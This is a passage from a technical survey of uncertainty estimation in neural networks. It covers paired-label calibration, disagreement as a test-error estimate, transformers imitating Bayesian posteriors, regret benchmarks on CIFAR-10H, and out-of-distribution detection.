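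The simplest of these losses scores each probability in Q against the label, using log loss or squared loss, and averages the scores. Both losses are convex, so a spread-out Q never does better than a single point at its mean. The loss is lowest when Q puts all its weight on 0.6, both after six heads in ten tosses and after 600,000 heads in a million. By contrast, the posterior predictor with the Beta(2, 2) prior has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points after the ten tosses and about 0.05 after the million.

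The common fix adds a penalty for each training example, equal to λ times the KL divergence between Q and a uniform distribution. This keeps Q from collapsing to a point, but λ then controls its width. With log loss, λ = 1, and a coin that has landed heads in exactly half its tosses, the best Q is a Beta(1.5, 1.5) distribution. Its standard deviation is 25 percentage points, compared with 29 for complete ignorance. The width is the same after two tosses as after a million, because the loss and the penalty both grow in proportion to the number of tosses. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 5 points for any number of tosses.

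Bengs and colleagues set two minimal requirements for a suitable loss. First, the expected uncertainty must fall as data accumulate. Second, Q must converge to the true probability. They prove that the penalized loss fails the first requirement when λ is too small and the second when λ is too large. The proofs may leave a range of λ uncovered, although Bengs and colleagues argue that tighter bounds would narrow it. A developer could lower λ as the dataset grows, but the schedule would then determine how much uncertainty the network reports.

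They also simulated coins with up to 100,000 tosses, and Q did narrow with more data, at about the same rate as an exact posterior. This is what one would expect if the penalty counted once for the whole sample instead of once per toss. The width still depended heavily on λ. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of Q was 0 bits at λ = 0.00001, 4.9 at λ = 0.1 and 8.2 at λ = 10. Complete ignorance would be 9.97 bits.

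The difficulty is that no observation records how uncertain a reasoner with the same training data should have been. Labels record only outcomes, and a loss can compare a predicted probability with many of them.

### Two labels for each input

We can tell the two situations apart by getting a second, independent doctor's opinion on each X-ray. The two doctors will disagree half the time if every scan is ambiguous, and never if every scan is clear.

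In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) build a training method on this observation. The model learns to predict two labels for the same input and may use one when predicting the other. They compare this to a student peeking at a neighbour's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. Seeing that one doctor chose "cast" leaves the probability that the other did too at 50% for the ambiguous scans, but raises it to 100% for the clear ones.

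The size of this change can be used to measure the gap exactly. Let m be the model's probability for a label y, and let c be its probability for y after it has seen y once for the same input. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the pair predictions are calibrated, m(c − m) equals the variance of the true probability across the inputs that the model doesn't distinguish. This variance is also the average squared gap between the model and the truth in that group. Two independent labels for the same input both equal y with a probability equal to the square of the true probability. The average of these squares across the group is mc, and subtracting the squared mean, m², leaves the variance. The variance is 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.25 for the clear ones.

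Markov's inequality then limits how often the gap can be large. If the variance is 0.0005, the true probability lies within ten percentage points of the prediction for at least 95% of the inputs in the group. Similarly, for generated text, one minus the average of the ratio m/c is an upper bound on the share of responses that the true source would never produce.

Johnson and colleagues tested this bound on a small language model trained to make true statements about the digits of π. Early digits appeared more often in training. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the ratio for "Sure, that's six" was 0.25. The rate of false statements was generally slightly below the bound. But some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed responses had ratios around 10,000. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting ratios far from 1 in either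 direction.

On the repeatedly labelled CIFAR-10H photographs, an ensemble of eight networks predicted a variance of 0.014, summed over the ten classes, when the actual squared gap was 0.053. The best pair model, which was as accurate as the ensemble on this task, predicted 0.054 when its actual squared gap was 0.052. Adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image made the task harder. The ensemble's squared gap rose to 0.148, but its predicted variance stayed at 0.014. The pair model predicted 0.153, and its actual squared gap was 0.150.

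Two independent labels for the same input can also reveal errors in a model that isn't calibrated. Suppose the model gives a yes-or-no outcome a probability r, and the true probability is p. If r is subtracted from each label, coded as 0 or 1, the product of the two results has an expected value of (p − r)². Averaging this product over many inputs therefore estimates the average squared gap. When the model gives 0.95 and the true probability is 0.10, the expected product is about 0.72, even though an ensemble whose members all gave 0.95 would have an epistemic score of zero.

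Johnson and colleagues use this to correct the model's variance estimates. They divide the products by those estimates on a held-out set, take an upper confidence limit for the average ratio, and enlarge the estimates by that factor. The resulting intervals hold without assumptions about the true probabilities. They hold for a chosen share of inputs from the same distribution as the held-out set, so they may fail on every input of some rare type, and they are not guaranteed to hold if the distribution changes.

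### Higher-order calibration

Pairs reveal the variance of the true probabilities within a group. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to the whole distribution of those probabilities. Their predictor outputs a mixture, such as "half of these scans have a probability of 0% and half have 100%". It is higher-order calibrated if, for every mixture it outputs, the true probabilities of the inputs that receive that mixture have exactly that distribution.

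For such a predictor, the mutual information of a mixture equals the average regret over the inputs that are assigned that mixture. The derivation is the same as for the Bayesian learner, except that the average is over real inputs instead of hypotheses. The theorem therefore needs no prior, and it holds even if the model family excludes the truth. It does require the calibration, which a developer has to establish with repeated labels.

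With k labels per input, the developer can compare the predicted mixture with the observed label counts. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. By the paper's bound, reducing this error to 0.1 takes 100 labels per input for two classes and 2,500 for ten. Estimating only the noise takes far fewer labels, and two per input are enough if noise is measured by a quadratic version of entropy.

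The number of inputs can be a larger obstacle. One method sorts the inputs into groups and records the label counts in each. For ten labels per input and an error of 0.1, the theorem guarantees the result with about 2,100 inputs per group for two classes and about 13 million for ten, though fewer may be enough. Ahdritz and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10H with 100 groups and only 5,000 calibration images, and the noise estimates still became more accurate as k increased. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views that people recognized easily, while those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures.

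The guarantee concerns the average over a group, so a rare confident error can still receive a low uncertainty score. Suppose that 1,000 scans receive the same output, and that 999 of them clearly need no cast and one clearly does. A higher-order calibrated predictor gives each scan a 0.1% probability of needing a cast and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.008 nats, which is the correct average regret for the group. The regret on the one scan that needs a cast is 6.9 nats. Only a predictor that distinguished this scan from the others could have given it a higher score.

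Repeated labels are also often unavailable because, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out, some outcomes, such as a patient's health outcome, happen only once. Several experts can label the same scan, but the calibration is then relative to expert opinion, including any errors the experts share.

### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Disagreement between models may be more useful for estimating an overall error rate than for flagging individual inputs. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often each pair gave different answers on new, unlabelled images. On three image datasets, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

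Networks trained on identical data disagree far more than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues explain the match between disagreement and test error with a theorem about the ensemble of all networks that the training procedure could produce. The ensemble's probability for a class is the share of networks that predict it. If these probabilities are calibrated on some distribution of inputs, the expected disagreement rate on that distribution equals the expected test error.

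If 80% of networks answer "cat" for each image in a group and 20% answer "dog", two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the images show cats and 20% show dogs, so a random network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If all the images show foxes, the networks still disagree 32% of the time but are always wrong.

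The theorem allows test inputs from a different distribution than the training data, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on them. Jiang and colleagues checked this by training networks on one style of image and testing them on another, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, the equality held approximately in nine of the twelve combinations. It failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

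Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The method is attractive because it needs no labels, but checking calibration on a new distribution requires them. They also found that ensembles are less calibrated where their members disagree more, even on familiar data, so it is risky to assume that calibration carries over from the old distribution. The estimate is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a warning would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about this to the final version of their paper.

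Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem doesn't depend on having several models. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the averaged prediction would have if its probabilities were correct, and the same result applies to one network that outputs probabilities. For example, a model that gives class A a probability of 20% and class B 80%, and draws its answers at random with these probabilities, has an implied error rate of 32%. If class A actually occurs 70% of the time, the true error rate is 62%. Disagreement here measures total uncertainty, including noise, so a high rate doesn't show that the models have more to learn.

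### Confidence far from the data

ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, become more confident on inputs extremely far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data and how to mitigate the problem* (2019).

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The network has finitely many units, so these patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries.

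A straight line outwards from the origin through an input x can't return to a region after leaving it, because each region is convex. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one it never leaves. From that point on, each class score changes at a constant rate with distance. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class's lead over all the others grows without limit. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, then gives that class a probability that approaches 100%.

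This happens quickly because of the exponential. If the lead over a single rival grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, starting from zero, the probability is 99.3% after ten units and 99.995% after twenty. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, slows the growth but doesn't change the limit.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary images because their pixel values have a fixed range, so an input can't move arbitrarily far in any direction. How confident a network becomes within that range has to be measured. Hein and colleagues also prove that the problem depends on the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each unit's response fades with distance from a stored point, so the class probabilities become nearly equal far from all these points.

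An ensemble of ReLU networks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Far enough from the training data, nearly every member gives some class a probability close to 100%, so the members' individual entropies approach zero and the mutual information score depends only on which class each member favours. If five members split three to two between two classes, the score approaches 0.67 nats. If all five favour the same class, it approaches zero, however far the input is from the training data.

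## Experiments in which the ideal predictor is known

To measure how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones, researchers either generate data from a process whose ideal predictions they can calculate or use datasets with many human labels for each input. They can then check whether an uncertainty score is high where the gap is large.

### Transformers compared with an exact posterior

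*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller et al., 2022) showed that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn to imitate a posterior predictor. The training program repeatedly draws a new hypothesis from a prior, generates a small dataset from it, and trains the network to predict some of the outcomes from the others.

To see why this works, suppose each training sequence comes from a new coin whose bias follows the Beta(2, 2) prior used earlier. Of all the sequences with six heads in the first ten tosses, 57% have heads on the next toss. The network never receives a coin's bias, but its log loss is lowest if it gives heads a probability of 0.57 after those ten tosses, the same probability the posterior predictor gives. Training has put the prior into the network's parameters, and the ten tosses in the input serve as the data.

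Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, compared transformers with a posterior predictor that had the correct prior, using sequences of symbols that were each generated from newly drawn parameters. No predictor that sees only the symbols can have a lower expected log loss than this posterior predictor. They report the transformer's excess loss over it in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

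Their simplest test used coins. One transformer trained on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. Each matched its own posterior predictor at every bias tested and after any number of tosses. The first transformer has the more useful prior for coins with a bias of 20% or 80%, and its total loss on them over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The exact posterior predictors differed by 2.290 bits.

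In the harder tests, each of 64 symbols stood for a hidden pair of values, and each value followed its own Markov chain, meaning its next state depended only on its current one. A predictor that uses the pairing has to learn two 8 × 8 tables of transition probabilities instead of one 64 × 64 table. When every sequence used the same assignment of pairs to symbols, the largest gap was 0.124 bits for a transformer with two layers and just under 0.05 bits for one with four layers.

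In another version, with 16 symbols, the assignment changed from sequence to sequence, so the transformer had to infer it from the symbols. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had a regret of 0.134 and 0.143 bits in two runs, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a predictor that ignored the pairing. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the exact posterior predictor's 0.038. A close match thus depended on the size of the network and the amount of training. The smaller networks missed the pairing, which an ideal predictor could have inferred from the same symbols.

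Other studies also show that the match can be close. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) mixed several families of tasks, so the network first had to infer which family an input came from. The transformer closely matched the exact predictor for the mixture. With enough examples, it also approached a predictor that was given the correct family from the start. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarizes work by Reuter and colleagues, who had transformers output whole posteriors instead of single predictions. These posteriors were often close to those from slow, high-quality sampling methods.

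All these experiments use small artificial problems. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so a model that behaves like a Bayesian reasoner may only have learned a useful shortcut. The gaps are also averages. Feder and Urbanke's largest models came within 0.01 bits (0.007 nats) per symbol of the ideal predictor, but by the calculation given earlier, that average would still allow a gap of 10 nats on up to 0.07% of predictions.

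### Tests outside the training tasks

A trained network can depart from the exact posterior for its training distribution and do better on new tasks as a result. Raventós and colleagues showed this for linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). With few training tasks, the transformer behaved like a posterior predictor whose prior contained only those tasks, and it failed on new ones. Above a certain number of tasks, it behaved like a predictor with a smooth prior over all possible tasks and solved new ones, although the exact posterior would still have ruled them out.

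Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, tested whether an epistemic score reveals this kind of failure. Their transformer received triples (x, y, z), where z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number p. It then had to find z for a new x and y without being given a and b. Each pair (a, b) was one task, and they varied the number of training tasks from 32 to 512. With 256 or more, the network was accurate on new tasks as long as x and y were familiar. It was accurate on new tasks with new inputs only at the highest task counts and with a suitable share of the available training data.

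Qchohi and Rossi estimated uncertainty with two approximate Bayesian methods. With few training tasks, epistemic uncertainty made up most of the total, and it fell sharply at 256 tasks, where accuracy on new tasks rose. The epistemic score therefore gave a useful warning without labels, but about the network as a whole rather than particular answers. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty stayed high, although an ideal reasoner with a few dozen correct triples would have almost no uncertainty of either kind, since two suitable triples are enough to determine a and b. The division into two kinds was unreliable here, even though the change in the epistemic score was informative.

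A network can also closely match the posterior predictor outside its training tasks while both are badly wrong. Feder and Urbanke tested transformers trained on the 64 paired symbols on sequences in which the symbols' labels had been shuffled. After the shuffling, the two values in a pair, as defined by the training assignment, were no longer independent, but the posterior predictor's hypotheses included only independent pairs.

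Suppose the next pair is either (0, 0) or (1, 1), with equal probability. Each value alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a predictor that assumes independence gives all four possible pairs a probability of one quarter. Its log loss is 2 bits per prediction, compared with 1 bit for the Bayes-optimal predictor. More data can't reduce this regret of 1 bit, because the predictor has already learned each value's distribution perfectly.

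For one group of shuffled sources, Feder and Urbanke calculated that the regret would approach 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the posterior predictor's regret was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. This is a shared error, and even an exact mutual information score would barely reflect it. The two transition tables contain 112 free probabilities, so a standard large-sample approximation puts the expected regret after 1,024 symbols at about 112/(2 × 1,024) nats, or 0.08 bits, which is almost thirty times too low.

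The match also held when the source changed partway through a sequence. Feder and Urbanke replaced both transition tables after 256 symbols without any signal to the predictors. At symbol 1,024 the change was still adding 0.350 bits per prediction to the transformer's loss, close to the calculated 0.345, because the old symbols still counted as evidence. Users of networks trained on synthetic tasks face the same problem if their data don't resemble those tasks. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that the learned prediction strategies may then fail to transfer.

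### Image classifiers and the Bayes error

Nobody knows the true distribution of ordinary images, so *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen et al., 2021) used realistic generated images whose Bayes error, the error rate of the Bayes-optimal predictor, is known. The images came from normalizing flows, networks that turn random numbers into images by a reversible transformation. If the random numbers for each class follow a Gaussian distribution, one can compute the lowest possible error rate for telling the classes apart. The transformation loses no information, so the images have the same Bayes error as the random numbers.

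For two equally common classes with clouds of the same shape, the Bayes error is 16% if the centres are two standard deviations apart and 2.3% if they are four apart, so experimenters can choose how hard the problem is. Theisen and colleagues found that leading classifiers came very near the optimal accuracy in some cases but not in others. Ishida and colleagues (2023), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimated the Bayes error of existing datasets from labels that express uncertainty. Their results suggested that recent networks had reached, or were about to reach, the Bayes error on standard benchmarks.

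A model can have an error rate near the optimum without having probabilities near the true ones. Paplhám and colleagues compared a network's probabilities for the CIFAR-10H photographs with the spread of the human labels. The network had trained on 45,000 other photographs with one label each. It agreed with the most common human label 95% of the time, but its average regret under log loss was 0.34 nats. Networks trained on fewer photographs had higher average regret, at 2.19 nats with 2,000 photographs and 0.59 with 10,000.

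### The part of the error that retraining reveals

Jiménez and colleagues used the oscillating curve described earlier, which they had designed themselves, to find out which parts of the gap an epistemic score includes. They drew 20 training sets from it and trained 10 networks on each, with different random starting points. The spread of all 200 predictions measures how much a prediction depends on chance. The distance between the average prediction and the true curve is the bias.

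The variance of the predictions is the average variance among networks trained on the same data plus the variance between the averages for different training sets. Suppose three networks trained on one dataset predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for some input, and three trained on another dataset predict 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. An ensemble trained on either dataset would show a spread of about 0.1, although training it on the other dataset would move its average prediction by 1. If the true value is 4, the average of all six predictions, 2.5, is also off by 1.5, and neither variance includes that error.

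The measurements followed this pattern. With 100 training points, the full variance averaged 0.041, but the estimate from a ten-member ensemble averaged only 0.007. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. Bootstrap ensembles also vary the data, so they should capture some of the variation between datasets, but their estimates were even lower, at 0.006 and 0.003. Jain and Bates had shown that the bootstrap gives the right answer in large samples when the model family contains the truth. These experiments were far from those conditions, with only a few hundred points and a curve that the networks could not fit.

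None of the scores included the bias, which was often larger than the reported uncertainty. With 100 points, the ordinary ensemble deviated from the true curve by 0.147 on average, while its reported standard deviation was about 0.08. More data made the ensemble more certain even in the region where it was still systematically wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues also explain where the bias goes. Many regression networks output a variance along with their prediction, and training adjusts this variance to match the squared errors. Its expected value is therefore

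(true value − prediction)² + noise variance

If the noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network learns a variance of 0.26, almost all of which appears as aleatoric uncertainty. A developer could notice the problem at this input from the total uncertainty, but not from the epistemic score alone.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic scores as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better knowledge could remove. This fits most of the eight methods they tested, but not all. With 100 data points, a Bayesian network with a sampled posterior gave a variance of 2.13, about 50 times the variance measured by retraining. A Bayesian network with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained parameters, gave 4.21, about 100 times the retraining variance. They attribute such high values to a failure to learn the data, so a high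 score from these methods may only show that the method is working badly.

### How the regret benchmark works

Paplhám and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether scores detect the gap on real images. They evaluated fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, on eight datasets from the DCIC collection, which covers subjects such as plankton and tree species, and on APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs for which several people guessed each person's age. The methods included ensembles, MC dropout, evidential networks, feature-based scores, and several approximations to a Bayesian posterior. They trained 1,050 networks for the study and retrained almost 22,000 more models for one of the comparisons.

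For each test image, the share of people who chose each label serves as the true distribution p. The regret of the network's prediction q then depends on the loss:

- Under log loss, it is the KL divergence between p and q.
- Under the Brier loss, it is the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities.
- If the loss only counts wrong answers, it is the share of people who chose the most popular label minus the share who chose the network's label.

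Suppose that 90% of people label an image "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 55%. The regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier loss. If the loss counts only wrong answers, the regret is zero, because the network also answers "cat".

The benchmark builds on Franc and Paplham's rule of abstaining where regret is high. It accepts images in order of increasing uncertainty score and computes the average regret of the accepted images at every level of coverage. Paplhám and colleagues plot average regret against coverage and call the area under the curve the regret–coverage area. The area is small if the score puts the high-regret images last. They normalize it so that a perfect ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1.

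The table gives the results of six methods on CIFAR-10H under log loss, using each method's epistemic score. SWAG approximates a posterior from the parameter values that a network passes through late in training. DDU measures how sparse the training features are around an input, and NatPN is related to the evidential networks. The OOD images come from CIFAR-100, which is similar but has different classes.

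| Method | AUROC for OOD images | Normalized regret area | Raw regret area (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.861 | 0.153 | 0.814 | 90.3% |
| SWAG | 0.822 | 0.246 | 0.112 | 90.0% |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.438 | 0.156 | 95.2% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.902 | 0.478 | 0.136 | 95.9% |
| MC dropout (10% of units off) | 0.834 | 0.540 | 0.197 | 94.9% |
| NatPN | 0.256 | 1.858 | 0.514 | 94.7% |

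The median normalized area of the fourteen methods was 0.48, so a typical epistemic score improved on a random ordering about half as much as a perfect score would have. NatPN's score was much worse than random.

The normalized area measures only how well a method orders its errors, so it doesn't show which method is best to use. The evidential network ordered its errors best but had by far the most regret. At a typical level of coverage, its accepted images had six times the regret of the ensemble's. A user who wants accurate probabilities would do better with the ensemble or SWAG.

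### Agreement with other tests of uncertainty

Researchers usually grade epistemic scores on other tasks because they can't compute regret. Paplhám and colleagues ranked the fourteen methods on each task and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10H under log loss, the regret ranking had a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking for OOD detection on similar images and 0.04 with the ranking for OOD detection on very different ones. The regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93, so unstable results don't explain the low agreement between tasks.

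With only fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so the data don't rule out a moderate relationship. But NatPN, which ranked last on both tasks, raises the two low correlations. Without it, they would be −0.03 and −0.20. The median correlation on the DCIC datasets was 0.21, after leaving out three datasets with unstable regret rankings. Correlations on APPA-REAL were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

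OOD detection measures how unusual an input is, which need not match how wrong the model's answer is. For example, on the DCIC dataset MiceBone, DDU had the best AUROC of all methods for detecting OOD images, at 0.974. But its normalized regret area on ordinary images was 1.18, which means it was worse at finding regret than a random ordering.

Another common test is active learning, in which a program uses the score to choose which inputs people should label next, retrains the model with the new labels, and records how much its accuracy improves. This test's ranking of scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the regret ranking on CIFAR-10H and a median correlation of −0.06 on the DCIC datasets. Paplhám and colleagues also let the program choose images by their true regret, which a perfect epistemic score would equal. On the seven DCIC datasets large enough for the test, this was usually no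 better than choosing at random. Ordinary scores such as the entropy of the prediction led to better models in 79 of 81 comparisons. A label is most useful if it improves predictions on many other inputs, and an image with high regret may be too unusual for that.

The ranking of scores by selective prediction agreed closely with their ranking by regret, with correlations of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H and 0.92 on APPA-REAL, and a DCIC median of 0.81. Selective prediction orders images by total expected loss, which is noise plus regret. On CIFAR-10H, true total loss and true regret order the images almost identically (correlation 0.99), so a score that does well at one task nearly always does well at the other.

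This happens because the networks were trained on single labels and are often too confident about ambiguous images. Suppose people are evenly split between two classes for an image, and the network gives one of them 98%. The noise is 0.69 nats and the regret is 1.27 nats. On a clear image where the network gives the right class 98%, the noise is zero and the regret is 0.02 nats. The ambiguous image ranks higher on both noise and regret, so a score that detected only ambiguity would also pick out the images with high regret.

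Separating the two kinds of uncertainty had little benefit on CIFAR-10H. Under log loss, total uncertainty identified regret better than the epistemic score for twelve of the fourteen methods, and the choice made no difference for the other two. The gap was much larger when only wrong answers counted. The ensemble's normalized regret area was 0.347 with the epistemic score and 0.066 with total uncertainty. For the Laplace approximation, the figures were 0.969 and 0.103.

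This is probably because the epistemic score, as shown earlier, is zero whenever all members favour the same class. If the members almost never disagree about the class, nearly all images have the same score and ranking them by it is close to random. The mistakes were still detectable because the averaged probabilities were lower on those images. Replacing total uncertainty with its epistemic part can therefore make wrong answers harder to find.

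The choice of loss also changes which method looks best. The evidential network ranked first under log loss, second under a loss that counts only wrong answers, and thirteenth under the Brier loss. Across all methods, the regret rankings for any two of these losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

### Datasets where total loss and regret differ

The DCIC datasets have repeated labels for the training images too, so a network can train on each image's distribution of labels. It can then learn that people disagree about certain images and give those images intermediate probabilities. Training on the distributions lowered the regret's median share of the total expected loss from 59% to 37%, and the correlation between total loss and regret from 0.95 to 0.76.

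Once a network handles ambiguity well, minimizing total loss and minimizing regret can require rejecting different images. Suppose the network correctly gives each class 50% on an evenly split image, but gives "cat" only 55% on an image that everyone recognizes as a cat. The first image has a total loss of 0.69 nats and no regret, while the second has a total loss of 0.60 nats, all of it regret. If the network can reject only one image, it should reject the first to minimize total loss, but the second to minimize regret.

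Two DCIC datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6, come closest to this situation. Regret made up only 34% of the total loss on Pig and 23% on Treeversity#6, and the correlation between total loss and regret was about 0.5 on both. On Treeversity#6, the methods' rankings by selective prediction and by regret had a correlation of only 0.25, even though the regret ranking was stable between training runs. On Pig, the correlation between the rankings was 0.81, but no method identified regret well. The best normalized area was 0.75 and the median was 0.83, so the median method achieved only a sixth of the possible improvement over a random ordering.

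Separate estimates of noise and regret should be most useful on these datasets, because a developer could weight them to suit the task. Paplhám and colleagues measured the benefit with what they call the Pareto gap, the distance between a method's results and the best achievable combinations of coverage, total loss and regret. It is 0 for a perfect method and 1 for a random ordering. Optimally combining a method's two estimates, rather than using its best single score, reduced the gap by a median of only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. These results are optimistic, because Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds on the test images.

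### Limits of human labels as the truth

Annotators' votes are an imperfect substitute for the true distribution. If 2% of people would choose a second label for a photograph, there is a 36% chance that none of fifty annotators chooses it. Under log loss, a single accidental vote can also greatly increase the measured regret. If one of fifty annotators picks the wrong label by accident and the network gives that label a probability of one in a million, the measured regret is about 0.18 nats, even though the network's answer was right. That is more than half the average reported for the CIFAR-10H network. Errors that most annotators share have the opposite effect, since a network that reproduces them appears to have no regret.

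Paplhám and colleagues used one architecture per dataset, with three training runs, or five for APPA-REAL. The CIFAR-10H networks were all versions of ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, so the rankings might differ for larger models. The benchmark measures regret only on images from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't test whether the scores can be used to detect regret on unfamiliar inputs.

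Its summary figures average over all images and all levels of coverage, so a method can get a good normalized area by flagging many images with moderate regret, even if it gives low scores to a few confident errors. Measuring how often this happens would require selecting the images on which the network is confident but far from the human distribution, then checking how the score ranks them.

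## Benchmarks of out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a common substitute for measuring regret because it doesn't require labels for the test inputs. The assumption is that a model's regret is highest on inputs unlike its training data.

### The standard test

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel set up the test in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They treated one public dataset as normal and another as out-of-distribution (OOD), and used the classifier's top probability as the score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "OOD detection" and calls their score a baseline that is still hard to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection as a separate task from the start, testing whether the same score could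 pick out the normal inputs that the classifier got wrong.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They measured both the accuracy of the models' answers and the calibration of their confidence scores on the shifted data.

OOD inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. A semantic shift introduces classes that were not in the training data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs, for example, has no correct label for an aeroplane. A covariate shift changes how the training classes look, for example through snow or a different camera, and the model may still classify them correctly.

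*OpenOOD* (2022) standardized the test with four benchmarks and 35 methods. Its near-OOD sets contain new classes in a style similar to the training data, while its far-OOD sets also differ visibly in style. CIFAR-100 is one near-OOD set for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended the comparison to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. It also added a "full-spectrum" setting, which considers detection together with the model's ability to handle shifted inputs.

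Errors in how a benchmark is built can produce misleading results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose OOD set included one of the training classes. Correcting the error raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326, well below chance, to 0.911.

### What the ideal detector measures

Let p_id(x) be the density of normal inputs and p_ood(x) the density of OOD inputs. The best possible detector flags an input when the ratio

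p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

exceeds a threshold. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests. Flagging the inputs near x catches OOD inputs in proportion to p_ood(x) and causes false alarms in proportion to p_id(x). A detector with a limited budget of false alarms should spend it where each one buys the most detections, which is where the ratio is highest. The same ordering is best for every budget, so it gives both the highest AUROC and the lowest FPR@95.

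Suppose that 10% of a classifier's normal photographs are black and white, compared with 80% of the OOD photographs, and that a detector's only input is whether a photograph is black and white. The ratio of the OOD share to the normal share is 8 for black-and-white photographs and 0.22 for colour ones. The best detector therefore flags black-and-white photographs first, and its AUROC is 0.85. It remains the best detector however many black-and-white photographs the classifier gets right, because the ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the loss.

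Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a one-dimensional regression problem where they could calculate the ideal score for each task. Training inputs were scarce in one region, the noise was high in another, and the true curve oscillated rapidly in a third. The ideal OOD score rejected inputs where training data were sparse, while the ideal regret score rejected a largely different set, where the prediction was wrong. This helps explain why their rankings of methods by regret and by OOD detection barely agreed on CIFAR-10H.

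A developer can't calculate the ratio, because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will arrive. A shortcut is to ignore p_ood and flag inputs with a low p_id. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) shows how this can fail. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The OOD inputs then cluster around zero, where the density of normal inputs is highest. A detector that flags low density has an AUROC of 0.06, even though it uses the exact density of normal inputs. The ideal detector flags the inputs closest to zero and has an AUROC of 0.94.

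Similarly, a density model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that ranking inputs by the in-distribution density p_id alone is equivalent to ideal detection of uniform random noise. Telling photographs from noise is little help in telling familiar classes from new ones.

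### Current results on ImageNet

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 uncertainty methods with a single ordinary classifier. All the ImageNet models were based on ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The near-OOD sets were SSB-hard and NINCO. NINCO contains 5,879 images, each inspected to make sure it shows none of the ImageNet classes. The far-OOD sets were iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, and Textures, a set of close-ups of patterns such as stripes.

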